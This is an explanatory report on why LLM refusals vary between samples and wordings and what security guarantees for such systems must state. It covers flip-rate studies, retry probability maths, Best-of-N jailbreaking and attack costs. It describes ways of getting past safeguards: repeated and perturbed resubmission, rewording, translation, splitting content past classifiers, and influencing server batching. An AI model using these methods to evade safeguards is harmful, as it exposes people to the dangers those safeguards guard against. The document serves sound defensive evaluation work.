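# Security guarantees for AI systems that refuse probabilistically

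## What is a stochastic defence, and what would a security guarantee for it say?

A stochastic defence is a safeguard that can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. The most common example is refusal by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons or cyberattacks. But a model generates its answers partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply when the user sends the same request again.

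Most computer security deals with systems that behave more predictably than language models. A password check rejects the same wrong password every time, so a tester has no reason to try it twice. A language model may comply with a request it previously refused, which makes it hard to define security for such a system.

### How a model comes to refuse

Language models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software running it converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw can stray from the top-scoring token. The software divides every score by the temperature T before converting, so a token with score z_i has probability

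p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A low temperature widens the gaps between the tokens' probabilities, and a high one narrows them. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so by convention the software picks the top-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding.

*Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (Selvi, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, gives a harmless example. Selvi typed an instruction into a test application that should have made it always answer "Secure", but it answered "Insecure". A tester used to attacking databases, which respond the same way each time, might have concluded that the application was safe. Selvi sent the identical text several more times and got "Secure".

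As an invented example, suppose only those two words are possible and "Insecure" scores 6.9 points higher than "Secure". At a temperature of 1, a model that is working correctly will still produce "Secure" about once in 1,000 draws. Doubling the temperature raises the rate to about 3 in 100, halving the temperature lowers it to about one in a million, and at zero "Secure" never appears.

Real refusals are many tokens long. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, and the probability of refusal is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that amount to refusing. That probability depends heavily on the opening, since earlier work cited in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that safety behaviour sits mainly in the first few tokens. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found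 that, across four mid-sized models, 18 to 28% of harmful prompts drew different decisions when only the temperature and random seed changed.

### Requests, wordings and attempts

The *request* is the harmful goal an attacker pursues, however it is phrased. In Selvi's example, the request is to get the verdict "Secure" regardless of the facts. A *wording* is one specific text that puts the request to the model. An *attempt* is one submission of a wording and the one answer it receives, so Selvi made several attempts with a single wording. The *attack budget* is the number of attempts an attacker can make.

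A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) reads it while working for someone else and follows it. Selvi's line would have been an indirect prompt injection if it had been in a document the application was checking. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, credits Greshake and colleagues with showing that outside content can take control of an agent this way.

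*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt in three steps. The attacker samples a wording of a request q, the model samples an answer to that wording, and a *judge* (a person, rule or model) marks the result 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed one. The *per-attempt success probability* is the chance that the result is 1. It depends on the attacker and the judge as well as the model, so a more skilled attacker will have a higher probability against the same model.

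### The layers around the model

Trained refusals are usually one safeguard among several. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, groups technical safeguards by whether developers apply them during training, at deployment, or in monitoring after release.

In training, human raters score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers the raters prefer. Developers also write their own jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this second method a game of cat and mouse, because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

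At deployment, developers add classifiers, which are separate models that score text for danger. An input classifier scores the prompt and an output classifier scores the answer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used such a pair until its testers found ways to split the telltale content between prompt and answer so that neither looked dangerous alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the input classifier with one that scores the answer together with its prompt while the model is still writing. In their final version, a detector that uses very little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stage that uses more. That system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in ordinary traffic.

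That last figure matters because classifiers also block innocent users, and the developer chooses how many. In an account of the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. Widening the margin catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more legitimate ones.

Monitoring is slower and targets users more than individual answers. The developer searches past interactions for signs of misuse and can cut off access for the people responsible.

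Stacking these layers can help because one may catch what another misses. If two layers each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and found that requests that beat one tended to beat others, largely because answers to some requests are easier to extract from the underlying model. A developer who multiplies the layers' individual failure rates will therefore probably underestimate how many attacks get past all of them.

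It also matters whether a claim concerns the bare model or the whole defended system. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 review on the forum LessWrong, those two Anthropic products are the same model, and only Fable has the added classifiers. A failure rate measured on one could be badly wrong for the other.

### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the obvious source of variation. An operator can switch it off by setting the temperature to zero, but this does not quite make the system deterministic. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' prompts in batches, and the size and shape of the batch determine the order of the additions.

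Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on a small model. They compared its top-scoring token at 32,640 points in a set of texts, running each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed 62 times (0.19%), and only where the two leading scores were within 0.05. The same batch shape gives the same result every time, so the effect is not strictly random, but it is effectively random to a user because the batch depends on who else is using the service. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab calls this varying load the primary reason nearly all language model services give inconsistent results.

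Batching can also change whether a model refuses, though rarely. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, checked apparent changes by hand and found a genuine change in about 0.16% of cases. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspected cases, 22 changed again on standard software, and none changed on software that keeps the arithmetic the same whatever the batch. An attacker may be able to influence these changes. The threat model in *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) includes attackers who send many requests of varying lengths at once to change how the server groups them, which can change a decision very close to its threshold.

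Some defenders add randomness on purpose. In *smoothing*, the system runs a model on several randomly altered copies of an input and combines the results, for instance by majority vote. An attack that depends on an exact string of characters may fail on the altered copies. Unlike the noise from batching, this randomness has a distribution that the defender chose and knows exactly, so the defender can prove things about it.

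Then there is the attacker's choice of wording. In a log of test results it looks like one more kind of noise, since a changed phrase can change the answer. But it is not part of the defence, and a defender has no business assuming that wordings arrive at random. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, keep the two apart in their notation. Let f(z) be 1 if a safety detector correctly flags the altered input z, and 0 if it misses it. The smoothed detector's score on an input x is

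g(x) = E[f(z)], averaged over the random alterations z of x,

and the quantity that matters for security is

p_adv = min g(x_adv), over every input x_adv that the attacker is allowed to use.

A security guarantee averages over the defender's randomness and takes the minimum over the attacker's possible inputs, because an attacker who can find the worst input will use it.

### What a guarantee has to state

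*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a methods paper on testing defences in machine learning, argues that a defence needs a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and exactly what the defence promises. It adds that without a threat model, a claim of security is often impossible to falsify. For a system that refuses probabilistically, it would not be enough to say "it resists attack". A complete promise about Selvi's application might read as follows.

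> An attacker who knows how the application works and can type anything into it, but cannot see its random draws, has at most a 1% chance of getting a false "Secure" within 100 attempts. The probability is over the application's own sampling, and the bound holds for any wordings the attacker chooses.

This has five parts, and leaving out any of them makes the promise much weaker than it sounds.

The first is the attacker's access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a scale from white-box, where the attacker has complete access to the model and its defences, to no-box, where the attacker has no direct access. *Language Model Security Modules* assumes a level between these, which is sensible for a commercial service. Its attacker is an ordinary user who knows the design, and it treats the operator and the installed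 software as trustworthy. It is safer to assume the attacker knows the design, because a guarantee that relies on secrecy no longer holds if the design leaks.

The guarantee also has to define a successful attack. Cunningham and colleagues asked their testers to get answers to eight dangerous questions. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as one from an unprotected model, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions. Stricter or looser definitions could also be defended, and each would give a different failure rate for the same answers.

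Third, the guarantee should state the attack budget, which is the number of attempts the attacker can make. A bound on the success probability of a single attempt gives little assurance against someone who can make a million, because the chance of at least one success grows with every attempt.

The fourth part is the bound, here 1%, and it matters a great deal whether someone has proved it or only measured it. As Chen and colleagues explain, a failed attack gives only an upper limit on how robust a system is, because the attacker may have missed an input that works. Cryptographers prove their bounds under stated assumptions, and those bounds are so small that an attacker is very unlikely to succeed in any feasible number of attempts.

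The last part, what the probability is taken over, is the easiest to overlook. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) offers a *certificate*, a proved bound valid under stated assumptions, for SmoothLLM, a smoothing defence that randomly changes characters in the prompt. The probability is over the defender's random changes. The certificate assumes that the attacker cannot see those changes or adapt to them while the system is processing the altered copies. It also assumes that changing at least k characters of the text an attacker has appended will disable the attack with probability at least 1 − ε, so it does not cover an attack that still works when misspelled. Because a valid proof may not cover the attack a particular operator faces, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) separates establishing a guarantee under stated assumptions from justifying reliance on it in an application.

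### One failure in 1,000

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 wordings of one request, submits each once, and one gets past the defence. The observed failure rate is 0.1%. Even if that is also the true average across those wordings, at least three quite different situations could produce it.

| Chance of success for each wording | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for all 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
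| 10% for ten of them, zero for the rest | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100% for one of them, zero for the rest | 0.1% | 100% |

An average-case statement describes what happens to someone who picks a wording at random from the tester's list, which may be a fair model of an ordinary user who stumbles on a bad answer. An attacker can search for the best wording and keep using it, and in the bottom row that attacker succeeds every time. Even the right-hand column is optimistic, because it covers only the wordings the tester thought of.

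*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) develops an intermediate standard, "probabilistic robustness", which requires a system to withstand most alterations of an input instead of all of them. This is a reasonable aim when the alterations come from nature or chance. It is awkward as a security standard because the system in the bottom row withstands 99.9% of wordings, but an attacker needs only one from the remaining 0.1%.

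A worst-case theorem that no guardrail can be perfect shows that some failure exists. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* notes that its own result of this kind gives no lower bound on the average error and does not determine how likely an attack is to succeed. A system could fail in the worst case and still be safe enough for many uses.

If each attempt draws a fresh wording, as Feng and colleagues assume for simplicity, the per-attempt success probability is 0.1% in all three rows, so the tester cannot use it to tell them apart. The tester can learn more by resubmitting the one wording that worked another 100 times. Most likely none of these attempts will succeed in the top row, about ten will in the middle row, and all 100 will in the bottom row.

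## How much do refusals vary between samples and wordings?

Larsen submitted each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times to see how often a model's decision changed. The study, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, covers four open models: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B from Alibaba, and Gemma 3 12B from Google. The prompts came from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and had no jailbreak added.

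Each model answered every prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. A seed is the number that starts the random draws. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A prompt "flips" if its answers do not all get the same label.

| Share of prompts that flip | Temp. 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 answers |
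|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column is higher partly because a set of 20 answers is more likely to include differing ones than a set of five. Raising the temperature made the models less consistent but not more compliant. Full compliance was rarest at a temperature of 1.0, at 3.0% of answers, perhaps because the answers were less coherent.

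### What counts as unstable

The flip rate treats one odd answer in 20 the same as an even split. To tell these apart, Larsen defines a Safety Stability Index, the share of a prompt's answers that have its most common label:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / 20.

One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is 11/20 = 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. That was true of 6.7% of prompts for Gemma and 12.0% for Qwen 2.5, with the other two models in between.

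The index measures consistency, not safety. A prompt that always gets full compliance scores a perfect 1. One that gets 19 refusals and one full answer scores 0.95 and counts as stable, although an attacker with 20 attempts would have a good chance of success. Larsen also measures consistency, finding that a single answer from Llama matches the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0. A tester can use these rates to judge how well one answer reflects the model's usual behaviour, but an attacker is looking for the answers that differ from the majority.

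Among flips, only those into full compliance help an attacker who wants a full answer. On average across the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped when Larsen labelled full compliance, partial answers and refusals separately, and 11.4% flipped when Larsen merged partial answers with refusals. At least one of the 20 answers complied fully in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, about 13%. Larsen calculates that an attacker would need about two attempts to get a full answer from the median combination among those 454.

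### Judge noise and copyright

The judge causes some of the flips. Larsen looked at prompts for which a model gave five identical answers at temperature zero, so any difference in the labels must come from the judge. Haiku gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama, but on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. The judge alone therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at that temperature. The true number is probably higher, because this check leaves out prompts whose answers differed by only a trivial word or two. Haiku ran at a temperature of 1.0, which probably made its labels less consistent.

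A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers of two of the models and agreed with Haiku 89.1% of the time. Keeping only the answers on which they agreed cut the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. As Larsen points out, discarding disputed answers also discards borderline ones, where a model's answers are most likely to vary, so not all of the drop can be attributed to the judges.

Requests for copyrighted text dominate the unstable cases. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and found 112 about copyright, of which 89.3% were unstable. The figure was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and zero for self-harm, although the self-harm category had only 15 prompts. Larsen suggests that training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. That seems plausible. Another possible reason is that a request for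 a song or a chapter has an obvious halfway answer, such as a summary or a short extract, so it will attract "partial" labels more easily than most.

The overall flip rate depends heavily on what is in the test set. For someone worried about cyberattacks, the flip rate for hacking requests is more relevant, and it is much lower than the copyright rate but still not small.

### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

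At temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference, Llama's five answers were identical for only 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5's for only 17.6%.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that, when a model generates text, this variation comes from changes in batch size, not from a graphics chip's cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. When few prompts are processed together, the software may split one long sum between several cores to keep them busy and then add up the pieces. With a larger batch, it can leave each sum to a single core, which changes the rounding.

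Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. This software slowed generation, from 26 seconds to 42 in one test on a smaller model. An operator who fixed the random seed as a defence would also need such software, or the answers could still vary.

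A model's wording varies much more between runs than its decision to refuse. The Feynman answers diverged at the 103rd token, by which point a model has usually made clear whether it is refusing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests models on encoded prompts, repeated runs at temperature zero and found that 12 to 58% of answers were identical, while the refusal verdict changed in 1.0 to 4.3% of cases. About as many verdicts changed to refusal as away from it, so the average refusal rates hardly moved.

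Kadadekar's figures for batching are similar, with flip rates between zero and 2.39% across 15 small models. The models whose text changed most also tended to change their refusals most (a correlation of 0.91). These rates need some caution because they rest on automatic scoring. When Kadadekar read 63 apparent flips from an earlier test by hand, only 17 were real. Larsen's 5 to 12% at temperature zero is higher than any of these figures, but Larsen compares five answers at a time, uses three labels and includes the many copyright prompts.

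Models that reason at length before answering may be more sensitive to batch size and hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size and the type and number of chips could shift one small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% at temperature zero, because tiny early differences grew as the model reasoned. The experiment didn't measure refusals, but a model that decides whether to refuse while reasoning could be affected in the same way.

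### Different wordings of one request

All the variation so far is between answers to a single wording. Rewording the request adds more. Suppose a request has many wordings, and an attempt with wording w succeeds with probability p_w. If P is the average of p_w over all the wordings, the variance of one attempt's result (1 for success, 0 for failure) is

P(1 − P) = E[p_w(1 − p_w)] + Var(p_w),

where E[p_w(1 − p_w)] is the variation between samples of the same wording and Var(p_w) is the variation between wordings. Take the earlier example of 1,000 wordings with an average success rate of 0.1%. If every wording succeeds 0.1% of the time, none of the variance is between wordings. If ten of them succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do, about a tenth of it is. If one wording always works and the others never do, all of it is. Repeating a wording exploits the variation between samples, and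 searching for a better wording exploits the rest.

To separate variation between samples from variation between wordings, a tester needs several wordings of each request and several answers to each wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) put 647 harmful requests to Google's Gemma 4 31B in three wordings each, which differed in how openly they stated the aim, and sampled eight answers to each wording. The model complied at least once on 12 requests (1.9%) in the bluntest wording, 71 (11.0%) in the middle one and 340 (52.6%) in the least direct.

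Sampling luck cannot explain a gap that large. If blunt wordings typically had even a 5% chance of success per attempt, eight attempts would have produced at least one success on about a third of the requests. A better objection is that a softer wording may be a milder request that the model was right to answer. To check, Karne had the answers graded against the original request. Of the 344 requests that the model always refused in the bluntest wording but answered in a softer one, 297 (86%) received at least one answer that two separate graders both called harmful.

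Rewording can also change how a model treats harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested 2,000 harmless prompts that sound risky, along with five paraphrases of each, at temperature zero. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for the much older Llama 2 13B. The study examines how refused prompts differ from similar ones that the model accepted, but doesn't give a simple rate at which paraphrasing changes the decision. Its test for whether a paraphrase kept the original meaning was fairly loose, so some paraphrases may have changed the request.

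### Translation and tools

Translation doesn't affect every model's refusals in the same way. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) translated seven English test sets into 11 languages and ran two of Larsen's models on them. Outside English, Llama 3.1 8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused too many harmless ones.

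*LSR* (2026) reports a much larger effect. The refusal rate for matched harmful prompts fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. But *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) concludes that translating a harmful prompt into a language with little training data is no longer enough on its own to get past the safeguards of the models it tested, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

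Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. A model that misunderstands a question and answers a different one has neither refused nor given a harmful answer. Translation quality also matters. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* found more harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu with human translation than with machine translation, so a test that relies on machine translation can make safeguards look stronger than they are. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), where human annotators made the final judgment on each answer, found safeguards only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with the gap depending on the type of harm.

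Refusals can also depend on whether the model has tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared harmful requests in ordinary conversation with the same requests to models with tools. The models still detected the harm, but their threshold for refusing was different. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before any instruction to use it. A refusal rate measured in chat may therefore be a poor predictor of how often the same model refuses when working as an agent.

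### Do larger models waver as much?

Larsen leaves open whether models above 12 billion parameters are as unstable. Large commercial models certainly share the causes of instability, since they also sample their answers and run on shared servers. Their rates of instability may differ, though, and the best evidence on those rates comes from prompts that are mostly harmless.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026 at their default settings. Jordan took the prompts each model had refused once, excluding those from harmful test sets, and sent each one to that model four more times. The models usually refused again. The share of prompts that drew both refusals and answers was 1.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

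These numbers are rough. They leave out answers on which the two judges disagreed, and a more permissive rule puts every model between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan advises treating the numbers as orders of magnitude and not using them to rank the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's low figure may also be partly due to its default sampling, which looked nearly deterministic. I expect answers to vary less on clearly harmful requests than on these borderline requests, but Jordan's repeat test did not include any clearly harmful ones.

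*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested large models on 300 requests, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each worded three ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 behaved consistently across the wordings 87 to 89% of the time, and GPT-5.2 75% of the time. The study collected one answer per wording, so these figures combine the effect of rewording with ordinary sampling variation.

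Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, but this doesn't show, as Gondil concludes, that models are rarely split about evenly between refusing and complying. Three answers can normally give a rate of only 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so the gap would appear however much the models' answers varied.

Both studies mainly describe refusals that the model writes, but a commercial service can also refuse in other ways. In Jordan's first round of 7,664 prompts, a separate classifier blocked 794 of the requests to Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. Jordan excluded the classifier's blocks from the repeat test, so the 10.1% figure for Opus 5 covers only about half of the refusals its users would see.

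## Why does a small failure rate grow when an attacker can try again?

An attacker who fails can usually try again, and often needs only one success. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and N in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

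P(success within N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Average attempts to first success | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63.4% | almost 100% | 100 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% | 1,000 | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63.2% | 10,000 | 6,932 |

An attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed. The attacker always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, fails and is back at the start, so the average, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E. For an even chance of succeeding at least once, the attacker needs N attempts, where (1 − p)^N = 1/2. For small p, N is about 0.69/p, which is lower than the average because a few very long runs of failures pull the average up.

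If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who makes N attempts has about an N × p chance of succeeding at least once, as long as N is much smaller than 1/p. A defence that fails 100 times less often per attempt therefore gives about the same protection against an attacker who can make 100 times as many attempts. The hypothetical promise about Selvi's application allows at most a 1% chance of a false "Secure" within 100 attempts, which requires a failure rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

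### Averages over unequal requests

The formula describes a single request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that applying it to an average over different requests will generally give the wrong answer. Suppose we test two models on the same 100 requests. Model A has a 1% chance of failing on each request. Model B has a 10% chance of failing on each of ten requests and never fails on the other ninety. Both models fail on 1% of attempts on average.

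| Attempts at each request | Requests that fall, model A | Requests that fall, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | almost 100 | 10 |

For model B, the average greatly overstates how many requests an attacker can eventually get answered. It also understates how vulnerable the ten exposed requests are, since an attacker needs only ten attempts on average to get one of them answered.

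The average failure rate is the right measure if an attacker would accept any harmful answer. Feng and colleagues distinguish this case from repeated attempts at one request. If the attacker makes 100 attempts, each at a randomly chosen request, the chance of at least one success is 63% against either model. If the attacker picks one request at random and tries it 100 times, the chance is still 63% against model A but only 10% against model B.

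When some requests are more likely to succeed than others, a defence can also appear to get stronger during a test. After 20 attempts at every request, the attacker will have succeeded on about nine of model B's ten weak requests. The average success rate on the remaining requests will be about 0.13% per attempt, down from 1%, although the model has not changed.

The failure rate per attempt can be misleading. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two defences on Google's small Gemma 2 9B model, with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. One defence, which asks the model to assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. The classifier failed 22 times as often, but the attacker succeeded at least once on only 10 requests against it, compared with 12 against the self-assessment. The classifier's failures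 must have been concentrated in a few requests, because if they had been spread evenly, the attacker would have succeeded on nearly all 100.

### When attempts are independent

*The Great Pretender* (2026) sets out the usual assumption that each request has its own fixed success probability and that, given that probability, the attempts are independent. This is reasonable if the attacker starts a new conversation each time, the system samples a new answer, and neither side changes its approach.

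Sending a prompt many times doesn't always produce many separate attempts. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own experiment, where one attack used a fixed wording and the model ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The 100 answers differed only through the batching effects described earlier, so they amounted to one attempt repeated 100 times. The researchers reran everything at temperature 1.0. They now recommend counting the distinct answers, though a low count can also mean that a classifier is blocking every attempt with the same stock message.

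Attempts that use the same wording are also correlated, even when the model samples a new answer each time. Take the earlier example of 1,000 wordings with an average success rate of 0.1%. An attacker who picks a new wording at random for each of 100 attempts has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once, no matter how the success rate varies between wordings. If the attacker instead picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times, the chance is the same only if all the wordings are equally likely to work. It falls to about 1% if only ten of them ever work, and to 0.1% if only one does.

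The success probability can also rise during an attack if the attacker learns from earlier answers, or fall if the provider notices the attempts and responds.

A defender can still use the formula as an upper limit in these cases. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability at most p, whatever happened in the earlier ones. Each attempt then fails with probability at least 1 − p, so the chance of at least one success in N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For this limit to hold, p must be a worst-case probability rather than an average measured on a test set.

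### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of what retrying can do. The method resubmits a request with small random changes to its surface form until a judge marks an answer as harmful. It was tested on 159 requests from HarmBench, with up to 10,000 altered copies of each. It succeeded on 89% of the requests against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. Sending each request to Claude once, unaltered, had worked for one of the 159 (0.6%). The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 adds that the attack also worked on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

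These results are now out of date. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested fixed methods of disguising requests, which worked in 0.17% of roughly 50,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. These are shares of attempts, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of requests above.

The older data still show how much requests differ in difficulty. Attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded for 41% of requests within 100 attempts. If every request had been equally difficult, each attempt would have had about a 0.53% chance of success, and the formula would predict the values in the right-hand column below.

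| Attempts at each request | Requests that fell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prediction if all were equally difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 41% |
| 500 | 57% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 78% | almost 100% |

Some requests took many more attempts to succeed than others. To some extent, the same requests were hard for every model. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts needed, the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. They fitted a power law to the growth in success rate with more attempts, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that no fixed power law describes this growth.

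With 500 attempts at each request, changing the wording each time succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the same prompt, depending on the model. The attack also worked at a temperature of zero, where nearly all the variation came from the changes in wording. Its success rate was lower than at a temperature of 1, with the difference ranging from 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

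An attacker can get a harmful answer from a weaker model just by repeating the same request. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. When they sent each request once, none succeeded, according to their strictest judge. When they sent each request 100 times without changing the wording, half succeeded at least once, according to the same judge. An informal reading of the answers gave a figure of about 42%.

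Hughes and colleagues also resubmitted altered wordings that had already worked. At a temperature of 1, these produced a harmful answer again only about 30% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who had needed hundreds of attempts to find a wording would need a little over three, on average, to succeed with it again.

### What an attempt costs

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the first success costs c/p on average. For the models in Hughes and colleagues' experiment, that was often very little. They estimate that running the attack with 100 copies cost about $9 on GPT-4o and succeeded on half of the requests. Running it with 10,000 copies cost $866, about 100 times as much, and succeeded on 89%.

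An attacker can also use computing power to improve a prompt's wording instead of making more attempts. But according to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), one step of automatically optimising a prompt can take up to about 100 times as much computing as sampling one more answer. The paper's most efficient attacks combined both methods, and sampled far more answers than earlier optimisation attacks did.

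A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests, so an attacker can pay to find it once and then reuse it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated in July 2026 that finding one by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could only estimate a minimum cost for those models.

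Money may matter less to an attacker than time and the risk of getting caught. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring attackers' effort by how many harmful requests they can get answered in a given number of hours, with extra time added for each account ban. By this measure, a provider that detects repeated attempts can greatly increase the effort they require, even if each attempt costs a fraction of a cent.

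### Recognising a correct answer

The retry formula assumes that the attacker knows when to stop. A refusal is easy to recognise, but a wrong answer that sounds right may not be. Suppose each attempt has probability a of giving a correct answer that the attacker accepts, and probability b of giving a wrong answer that the attacker also accepts. The attacker stops at the first accepted answer, which is correct with probability

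a / (a + b).

Suppose that on each attempt, an attacker has a 1% chance of getting a correct answer and accepting it, and a 4% chance of getting a wrong answer and accepting it. The attacker will almost certainly accept an answer within a few hundred attempts, but there is an 80% chance that it is wrong. More attempts don't lower that chance unless the attacker also gets better at checking answers.

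Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem in harmless programming tasks. They had models write programs until one passed a set of tests, but the tests were incomplete, so some faulty programs passed. When they assigned a penalty to each faulty program, the best number of tries was often below ten, even with no penalty for the tries themselves. For a weak model and a large enough penalty, the best number was zero. The tasks that needed many tries tended to be the hard ones, where the program that finally passed was more likely to be faulty.

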